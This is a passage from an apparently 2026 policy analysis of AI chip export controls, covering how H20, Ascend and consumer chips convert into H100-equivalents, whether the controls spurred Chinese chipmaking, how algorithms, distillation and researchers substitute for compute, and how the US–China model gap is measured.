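| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 80 GB | 1.2 | 1.6 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.3 TB/s | 1.2 | 1.6 million |

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, affects how fast a language model can write. The model first processes the user's whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, so during decode it often spends more time reading than calculating.

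Take a model with 50 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, which fills 50 GB. An H100 can read it 66 times a second and an H20 80 times. Writing one token takes about 100 billion operations, two per parameter. A chip can serve several users with each reading, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users while the reading stays the same. Whichever takes longer sets the speed:

| Users served at once | Tokens per second, H100 | Tokens per second, H20 | H100s per H20 |
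|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 80 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 1,980 | 2,400 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 6,600 | 2,960 | 0.45 |
| 300 | 19,800 | 2,960 | 0.15 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users and the H100 at about 300. In practice the chip also has to read a stored record of each user's conversation, which helps the H20 when conversations are long. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models, which matches the top rows.

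An analyst should convert each kind of work separately, because the number of H20s needed to replace an H100 depends on the work. The lab that planned to use 1,000 H100s for training and 4,000 for serving customers would need about 6,700 H20s for training. It would need another 3,300 to 27,000 for serving, depending on how many users share each chip.

The cost of matching an H100 varies just as much. The order works out to about $12,300 per H20. If an H100 costs $30,000, matching its arithmetic with H20s costs $82,000, but matching its memory bandwidth costs only $10,000. Under the 2023 limits, a lab that mostly served chatbots to small groups of users could have spent less on H20s than on H100s. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* accordingly argued that controls aimed at training had neglected inference. The Institute for Progress reports that Tencent also installed some H20s in a facility used to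 train a large model, so buyers didn't use the chip only for inference.

The choice of measure also affects how much a policy change appears to loosen restrictions. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the policy change on the H200 cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. But the B300 has twice the memory bandwidth of an H20 and 1.7 times that of an H200, so the same change hardly narrowed the gap in bandwidth.

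H100e counts err in the other direction for AI agents, which work through long tasks with a lot of stored text. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that a GB300, the version of the B300 in Nvidia's large racks, scores eight times as high as an H200. Its peak rate of 8-bit operations is only about 2.5 times as high. A lab restricted to H200s would therefore be about three times further behind in running agents than the H100e figures suggest. The index also needs correcting, because a GB300 running the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached only about half the predicted speed.

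### Older and consumer chips

The A100, released in 2020, has 0.32 times the operations per second of an H100 and 0.45 times its memory bandwidth, based on figures from Blablová and Rahman (2025) in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. For the same calculations, the A100 needs 1.8 times as much electricity as an H100, and the V100, released in 2017, needs 3.4 times as much. The extra electricity use may matter less in China, where chips are scarcer than power, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

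Chips count as substitution only if they are still in use because of the cap. If a company would have retired 10,000 A100s but keeps them because the cap prevents it from replacing them, they add about 3,200 H100e. Chips it would have kept anyway add nothing, because they are also in the counterfactual.

Converting consumer cards into H100e overstates how useful they are in a data centre. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has about a third of an H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, but only 24 GB of memory, so the 50 GB model needs at least three cards. Those cards have to exchange data over a standard connection at about 64 GB a second, a fourteenth of the H100's link speed. Four thousand gaming cards could therefore run thousands of copies of a small model but be almost useless for training a large one. An analyst should check whether the model fits in a card's memory, and how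 much data its parts have to exchange, before converting the cards into H100e.

### Chinese chips

Huawei's output has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the company made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's share is much smaller after adjusting for chip quality, and smaller still when counting only its chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used in most leading AI chips.

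| Measure, 2026 | All Ascend chips | Share of Nvidia's output | Ascend chips with Chinese HBM | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.5 million | 25% | 240,000 | 4% |
| Peak operations, in H100e | 880,000 | 3.8% | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| Memory bandwidth, in H100s | 1.2 million | 5–6% | 300,000 | 1.4% |

The shares by operations and by bandwidth differ less than they did for the H20, because Huawei has had to economize on memory. Half of the year's chips are the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory and suits prefill. Another 430,000 are the older 910C, which uses foreign HBM that Huawei either stockpiled before the US restricted HBM in December 2024 or obtained through smuggling. That stock should run out in 2026.

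Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis had already forecast that processor factories would stop being the main limit as SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, expanded. In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

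All these conversions use the chips' specifications, not their measured performance. The 910C has 76% of an H100's peak speed, but Blablová and Rahman report that it reached about 60% of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which Epoch AI puts at 81,000 H100e, would do the work of about 64,000 H100s if its performance fell short by the same ratio (60/76).

Large training runs have gone worse. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and returned to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run. The Ascend chips therefore provided no usable compute for that job, regardless of their rated performance. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. Training entirely on Chinese chips is possible, however, as the Chinese company iFLYTEK reportedly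 did so first with a model released in January 2024.

Running models on Ascend chips is now routine. DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, and Alibaba and Tencent offered the model within hours of its release in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). An Ascend chip should therefore get a much higher conversion rate for inference than for training, at least until a leading lab reports a large training run on Ascend chips.

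Market share is a poor measure of how far China has switched to other hardware, because sales exclude older chips, smuggled chips and rented ones. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls and 50% by May 2025, and a year later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the figure at zero. Yet the Institute for Progress expects chips designed in the US to supply about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

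### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

An estimate of substitution should include only the domestic chips that exist because of the cap:

added domestic compute = output under the controls − output without them

Analysts disagree about whether the controls increased or reduced China's production of domestic chips. If Huawei would have made 500,000 H100e in 2026 without any controls, the controls increased its output by 380,000. If it would have made 2 million, using Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, the controls reduced China's supply of domestic chips by 1.1 million H100e, in addition to the foreign chips it couldn't buy.

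Some argue that the controls helped Huawei by guaranteeing demand. The controls weakened Huawei's main competitor in its home market, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all placed large orders with Huawei. These customers also find faults in Huawei's software, which helps Huawei improve it. Jin and colleagues cite research that links US restrictions to greater technological self-reliance in China. In *H200*, Lewis argues that clumsy export controls since the 1980s have often backfired because officials underestimated what other countries could develop.

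Their opponents answer that China was going to build these chips anyway. A 2017 state plan listed hardware as one of the country's weaknesses in AI, and the five-year plans adopted in 2016 and 2021 made technological self-reliance a national priority. Huawei was selling an AI chip by 2019. The Institute for Progress adds that Beijing can create demand for domestic chips at any time by restricting American ones, as it did with the H20.

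Both arguments are about demand, but supply has recently determined Huawei's output. When a company already sells every chip it can make, extra demand raises its prices before it raises production. The price of Huawei's 950PR reportedly rose by about 20% after DeepSeek released V4. Extra demand has therefore probably added little to Huawei's output in 2026, while US limits on memory and chipmaking equipment have reduced that output. Demand could matter more for factories that open in 2028 or later, since investors are more likely to fund them if they expect Nvidia to stay out of the market.

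Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the dispute:

- **Investment dates.** If the controls mattered, spending on AI chips and HBM should have risen faster after October 2022 than spending on Chinese chips that the same state plans supported but the US did not restrict, such as chips for cars.
- **Huawei's orders when American chips return.** A fall in orders after the H200 shipments of August 2026 would suggest that scarcity had been creating demand. The test works only where Beijing lets companies choose.
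- **Suppliers' plans from before the controls.** If CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had already scheduled its HBM factories before December 2024, the limits on HBM can't have caused them.

The investment comparison would be the most informative, because it directly separates the effects of the controls from those of the state plans. It still needs care because the US put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, so part of any response would have started then.

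### Clustering just below a limit

When products or data centres cluster just below a limit, that is evidence that the limit has changed someone's behaviour. Economists call this bunching and developed the test to study taxes. Emmanuel Saez found that self-employed Americans' reported incomes clustered at the point where a tax credit reached its maximum.

Two of Nvidia's chips for China fall just below the TPP thresholds. The H20 is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. The RTX 4090 has about 5,280 TPP, while the 4090 D, a version for China, has about 4,710, which is 2% below the main threshold of 4,800. Because few chip models exist, a histogram should count units sold instead of models. Blablová and Rahman report that about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s, which Nvidia designed to stay within the limits.

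For the November 2026 rule, the histogram would count data centres by how much capacity each supplies to companies from restricted countries. The analyst needs an expected number for each band, either from before the rule or from a smooth curve through the bands far from the threshold. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Capacity supplied (million TPP) | Expected data centres | Observed data centres |
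|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 20 | 22 |
| 11–12 | 18 | 45 |
| 12–13 | 16 | 2 |
| 13–14 | 14 | 3 |
| 14–20 | 50 | 10 |

There are 29 more data centres than expected just below the threshold of 12 million and 65 fewer above it. At most 29 of the missing 65 cut back to just under the threshold, so at least 36 must have cut much further or dropped these customers. The histogram therefore gives a rough idea of how many operators overreacted to the rule.

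The histogram can't show how much capability the customers lost. A customer whose supplier cut back from 13 million TPP to 11.9 million lost 8% of its compute at that site. If it rented the missing compute from an unconnected data centre, it lost almost no capability. Saez's result has the same ambiguity, since people can change the income they report without changing how much they work. An analyst would have to follow individual customers across all their suppliers to measure the loss.

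A smooth histogram wouldn't prove that the rule had no effect either. Licences would let some centres stay above the threshold, and nervous operators might refuse Chinese customers of every size. Hardware also comes in fixed blocks. A rack of 72 chips at 36,000 TPP each has about 2.6 million TPP, so an operator staying below 12 million could supply four racks, or 10.4 million, but not five. An analyst who looked only at the last band before the threshold would miss that cluster.

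## Replacing compute with algorithms, copied outputs and researchers

A developer that can't get more chips can try to reduce the compute it needs by adopting more efficient training algorithms, training on a stronger model's answers, or hiring researchers to look for further savings. Chinese developers have done all of these, and their models have improved quickly since 2022. That improvement is only weak evidence that the US controls have failed, because some of it would have happened without the controls and some came from advances that also reached American labs.

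### When better software offsets a cap

Suppose a cap holds the lab from the earlier example to 750 chips while an uncapped rival uses 5,000. A new algorithm cuts the compute needed for any model to a third, and both labs adopt it. The capped lab can now do what used to take 2,250 chips, but the rival can do what used to take 15,000, so the rival still has 6.7 times as much to work with. The capped lab's loss compared with having no cap is also unchanged, because without the cap it would have had the same algorithm and 5,000 chips.

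Better software therefore makes a cap less restrictive only if the cap caused the improvement or if the improvement helps the capped party more than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies the second condition to developers with little compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and a technique that helps everyone equally does not narrow that gap.

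The two conditions can give different results. If a shortage of chips led DeepSeek to invent a method that saves memory, the method offsets some of the capability DeepSeek loses to the controls. But if DeepSeek publishes the method and American labs adopt it, the gap between China and the United States stays the same.

Shared progress matters more for a worldwide cap set at a fixed number. Under the draft treaty described earlier, the largest cluster allowed to run unmonitored would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to train a given model falls to a third each year, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take 3.7 × 10^22 after three years, and the same cluster could train it in about ten weeks. This is why the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that limits on compute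 would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### How fast software improves

Researchers express software progress as effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms and data have reduced the compute needed for a given capability since some reference date. A run of 10^24 FLOP with an efficiency gain of ten has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP.

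In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the algorithmic efficiency of language models rose about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. People still quote this figure widely, but it covers an earlier period and only pre-training, the first stage of training. Later estimates from released models are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of sixfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other studies and gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

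Controlled experiments give much lower figures. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han describe training small models from scratch with published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates progress of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed.

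The estimated delay from a cap depends heavily on the assumed rate of software improvement. The last column below shows how long a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would take to match the rival's present model if the lab's compute stayed the same and its software improved at the given rate.

| Estimate | Coverage | Yearly gain | Time to make up a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small pre-training experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 5.1 years |
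| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 4.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 1 year |
| MIRI | All training, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 7–10 months |

The high estimates come from comparing released models. Analysts often find the models that reach a given score with the least compute and measure how quickly that amount falls. There are few such models, so a single pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that would be a gain of more than 200 million-fold.

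These comparisons can also make copying look like better software, because when a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs, analysts usually count only the small model's compute. *A Rosetta Stone* leaves out such models for this reason. However, Epoch AI notes that some studies still found fast progress after trying to exclude copied data. The slow rates are probably closer to what a capped lab would gain from algorithms and public data alone.

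### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues' estimate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the innovations from that period on small models and could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even after adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested. They extrapolate to a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 training budgets. Two changes make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers (352-fold) and a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling (3.7-fold). Both save more compute as training runs get larger.

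Such innovations make the curve K steeper. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that ten times as much compute lowers the avoidable part of a model's prediction error by about 19% with a transformer and about 14% with an LSTM. A tenfold cut in compute therefore reduces a lab's capability more now than it did in the LSTM era, although the capability-equivalent cut is 90% in both cases.

A capped lab may also have trouble discovering these methods, because they offer little advantage at small scale. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described the reverse problem, in which ideas look good in small tests and fail in large ones. A lab that can't run large tests could reject a good method or adopt a bad one.

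All this relies on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues ran their LSTM experiments below about 10^17 FLOP and extended the trend by five orders of magnitude. Leading Chinese labs train with more compute than even the extended trend covers, so nobody has directly tested how much a tenfold compute shortfall reduces their efficiency.

Patel and Han found in their experiments that data improvements cut the compute needed 12-fold, while better training recipes cut it only 3.7-fold. They suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare, while large models can train on poorer text without much harm. If so, better public datasets would help a capped lab more than rivals that can train larger models.

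### How much compute research needs

A capped lab could look for new algorithms itself, if it had enough compute for the experiments. About half of the 36 training advances that Barnett catalogued could have been developed under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

A cap on operations and a cap on hardware block different research. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took almost no operations to develop, but its developers used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. A cap of eight H100s would therefore have stopped the work, even though a cap on operations would have allowed it. A quarter of the advances needed a negligible number of operations, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without a full training run.

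The number of advances and the average compute they required don't show how valuable they were. The original transformer experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight older chips with about 1% of the speed of eight H100s. So even the stricter hardware cap would have allowed the development of the transformer, which was responsible for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. This is doubtful mainly because the catalogue mostly leaves out failed experiments and larger tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, with similar ratios at Chinese companies. Companies short of compute would be unlikely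 to use so much of it on experiments if a few chips were enough for algorithmic progress.

Barnett's sample also covers only pre-training and open models, so it misses whatever the leading closed labs have kept secret. On the other hand, the catalogue records how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner or use the same hardware for longer.

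If the compute used for each advance keeps growing at its past rate, the median advance in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s. It will also use 10^24 FLOP, excluding advances that need almost no operations. A Chinese company at the threshold of the November 2026 rule would have 758 rented H100s, about three-quarters of the number used for the median advance.

### Replacing compute with researchers

More researchers might make up for fewer experiments by choosing them better. How far this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With equal weights on the two inputs, their formula is:

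research output = (½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × staff^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity, and both inputs equal 1 before the cap.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's basic version explains this increase by the change in relative prices and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute and staff replace each other easily. But the companies' models were also growing, so a realistic experiment took more compute each year. A second version therefore measures research compute by the number of full-size training runs it could pay for. Its estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra staff can't replace missing experiments at all.

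The effect of a tenfold cut in research compute then depends heavily on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2.58, the exponent on compute is 0.61, and 0.1 to that power is 0.24. The average of 0.24 and 1 is 0.62, and raising that to the power 1.63 gives 0.46.

| Elasticity | Research output after a tenfold compute cut, same staff | Staff needed to restore output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
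| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0 | 10% | No number is enough |

The equal weights are an assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, output in the first row falls to 32%.

The last row assumes that the lab keeps testing ideas for models of the original size. If the cap also makes its main training runs ten times smaller, the lab can run as many experiments at that smaller size as it previously ran at the original size, and the second version predicts no loss of research output. But the lab would be learning what works for smaller models, and some of the best methods might show their value only at a scale it could no longer reach.

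Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant in the second version, which may be why staff appear unable to replace them. Records of how each lab's research compute changed over time would help more than a complex formula. Until such records are available, an analyst should calculate a cap's effect with both elasticities.

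AI systems now do some of the research as well, and they run on compute. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index has recently raised research productivity by about 9%. At that rate, if a cap made a lab's best model five points worse and the lab had to rely on its own models, it would lose about 35% of its research productivity, in addition to the loss from running fewer experiments.

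Hiring researchers counts as substituting for compute only if the lab wouldn't have hired them without the cap. Capped labs may also find it hard to hire the best people. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own large models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model mainly helps developers who are behind, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Distillation can therefore narrow the gap between developers in a way that shared algorithms can't.

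Copying published ideas is less one-sided. A small team of academics came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months. But American labs also read Chinese papers, and researchers move in both directions.

Epoch AI's evidence on distillation includes student models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The scores are for two mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

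| Model | Active parameters | GPQA Diamond | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 71.5% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 62.1% | 94.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 49.1% | 92.8% | 55.5% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 33.8% | 83.9% | 28.9% |

Distillation saved several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. Broader evidence also suggests several-fold savings. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data, though other parts of its training probably contributed to that saving. Epoch AI judges that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold.

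One reason for the limit is that small student models lose much of the teacher model's knowledge. Students may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks. To reason well in many settings, a model still needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which takes compute. A leading lab can also keep its best model to itself.

If distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, a lab with 750 chips can train a model as good as one it would have needed 2,250 chips to train without distillation. The capability-equivalent cut for its best model then falls from 85% to 55%, provided that it wouldn't have distilled with 5,000 chips. A lab that would have led the field with 5,000 chips wouldn't have, because it would have had no better model to copy. A lab that would have trailed even with 5,000 chips might have distilled anyway, so only the extra distillation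 it does under the cap reduces the cut.

The savings have made distillation part of the dispute over export controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting answers from its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, in violation of its terms. Anthropic argued that people wrongly take these companies' rapid progress as evidence that chip controls don't work, when much of that progress depends on American models. It added that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so controls limit it too.

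The alleged campaigns differed greatly in size. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, and Epoch AI estimates that these may have given the company 100 billion tokens of data. That is far more than the roughly 4 billion that can be enough to distil R1. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, or 1.2 billion tokens if they were as long as MiniMax's. The exchanges could therefore explain much more of MiniMax's progress than of DeepSeek's, although Anthropic's figures cover only its own models and only the exchanges it detected.

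US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in September. In July talks, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry with Beijing's encouragement. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to build a set of 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

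These documents show that distillation is common, but not how much compute it saves. To measure the saving, a developer could train the same student model twice with the same compute, once with the teacher's answers and once without, and then work out how much more compute the second version would need to match the first. The tests used to compare them should include abilities that the teacher's answers didn't cover, or the saving will look too large.

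### Moving compute to other stages

A cap on the size of a training run gives developers a reason to use compute where the rule doesn't count it. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of all training compute. Since then, developers have put much more compute into post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason.

Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on the hardest MATH problems, up from 50%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering. The two models would count the same under a cap on pre-training compute alone, and would differ only slightly under a cap on all training compute.

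Even a broad count misses some compute. Most rules leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, whose outputs a student model learns from. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, so a developer could stay far below a limit that the teacher exceeded. Regulators also generally don't count the compute used to build reward models, which grade another model's answers during training. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training. President Biden's executive order, unlike the EU's AI Act, did not count such data generation.

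Shifting compute between stages does much less to weaken a cap on chips, because every stage needs chips. A Chinese lab limited by export controls can move chips from pre-training to post-training if they are more useful there, but its American rivals can do the same.

A worldwide limit on training runs is easier to weaken in this way, because it doesn't restrict inference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost much more to run. Developers would have built reasoning models even without a cap, so only the extra thinking time they use because of the cap counts as substitution. For a lab that is also short of chips, that extra time can reduce the number of requests it can serve. If each answer takes twice as much compute, the same 750 chips can serve only half as many requests.

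## Estimating the capability that is lost

On Epoch AI's capability index, the best American model in April 2026 scored about 8 points more than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, one of the best Chinese models. Part of that difference might exist even if China could buy every chip it wanted:

observed gap = gap without the controls + capability China lost + capability the US gained

Export controls on chips may help the US, because its labs can buy chips that Chinese firms would otherwise have bought. If an 8-point gap between US and Chinese models included 1 point from that gain and 4 points that would have existed anyway, the controls would have lowered China's score by 3 points. Tests of AI models measure only the total gap, so splitting it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the controls.

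### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures the gap as a lag in months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and works out how long ago the leading US model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

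The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tests the models itself. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It combines the results with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

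CAISI then rescales ability so that a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task.

Other 2026 assessments of the gap between US and Chinese AI vary widely. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap was at a record low, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described Chinese labs as well behind and at risk of a nine-month lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*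 (2026) falls between these views.

| 2026 | What was compared | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best US and Chinese models | 2.7% | Stanford's AI Index |
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | 8 months | CAISI |
| June | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, which perform alike | 6 months | CAISI |
| July | Kimi K3 and the US frontier | A couple of weeks | Flanders-China |
| October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model on LiveBench (81.1 and 83.4) | 3% | The Business Times |
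| November | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months | Tom's Hardware, from Epoch AI |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index (47 and 65) | 28% | Tom's Hardware |

### Why 3% and seven months can both be right

A percentage gap depends on where the scale starts, which is often arbitrary. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, 159.4, a gap of 5%. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would be 13%, even though the models' abilities hadn't changed. Chess-style ratings, which several websites use to rank models by users' votes, have the same problem. When top models score around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means the higher-rated model wins roughly 56% of comparisons.

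The lag in months depends on the pace of progress. At 14 points a year, the rate mentioned earlier, an 8-point gap is a lag of about seven months. But the same scores can give other lags. Kimi K2.6 was roughly level with GPT-5, which had come out more than eight months earlier. After GPT-5, the US frontier hardly moved until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so Epoch AI's method gives a lag of only five months.

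Those figures also don't account for the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the US scores were exact, the model would be about eight months behind the best American models at the low end and level with them at the high end. Some of the uncertainty probably shifts all models' scores in the same direction, so the lag is likely less uncertain than this range suggests.

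### How the choice of tests changes the gap

Easy tests make models look more alike. CAISI's ratings imply that GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, a difference of 43 percentage points. If DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance is 95%, the difference is less than five points. In July, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 98% on a high-school mathematics contest, slightly more than Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, a test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. An average over many tests like the mathematics contest would suggest that the gap had closed.

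Developers also choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier instead of eight. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that, on the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Kimi K3 was far behind American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

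CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that favour American models afterwards. The choice of benchmarks still affects the answer, because CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, including cyber. Its method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. This is only roughly true, since GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only about four months behind on cyber tasks.

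Tuning a model to well-known tests can narrow the measured gap without making the model more useful. The best check is a test that developers have never seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench, which is not public, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Scores also depend on how the instructions are worded. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower, a larger difference than the US–China gap on LiveBench.

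If American labs hold back stronger models than Chinese labs do, leaving out unreleased models usually makes the measured gap too small. On a test of building software exploits, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available, scored 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for China's GLM-5.2. Leaving out Mythos Preview would have reduced the measured American lead from 36 points to 19.

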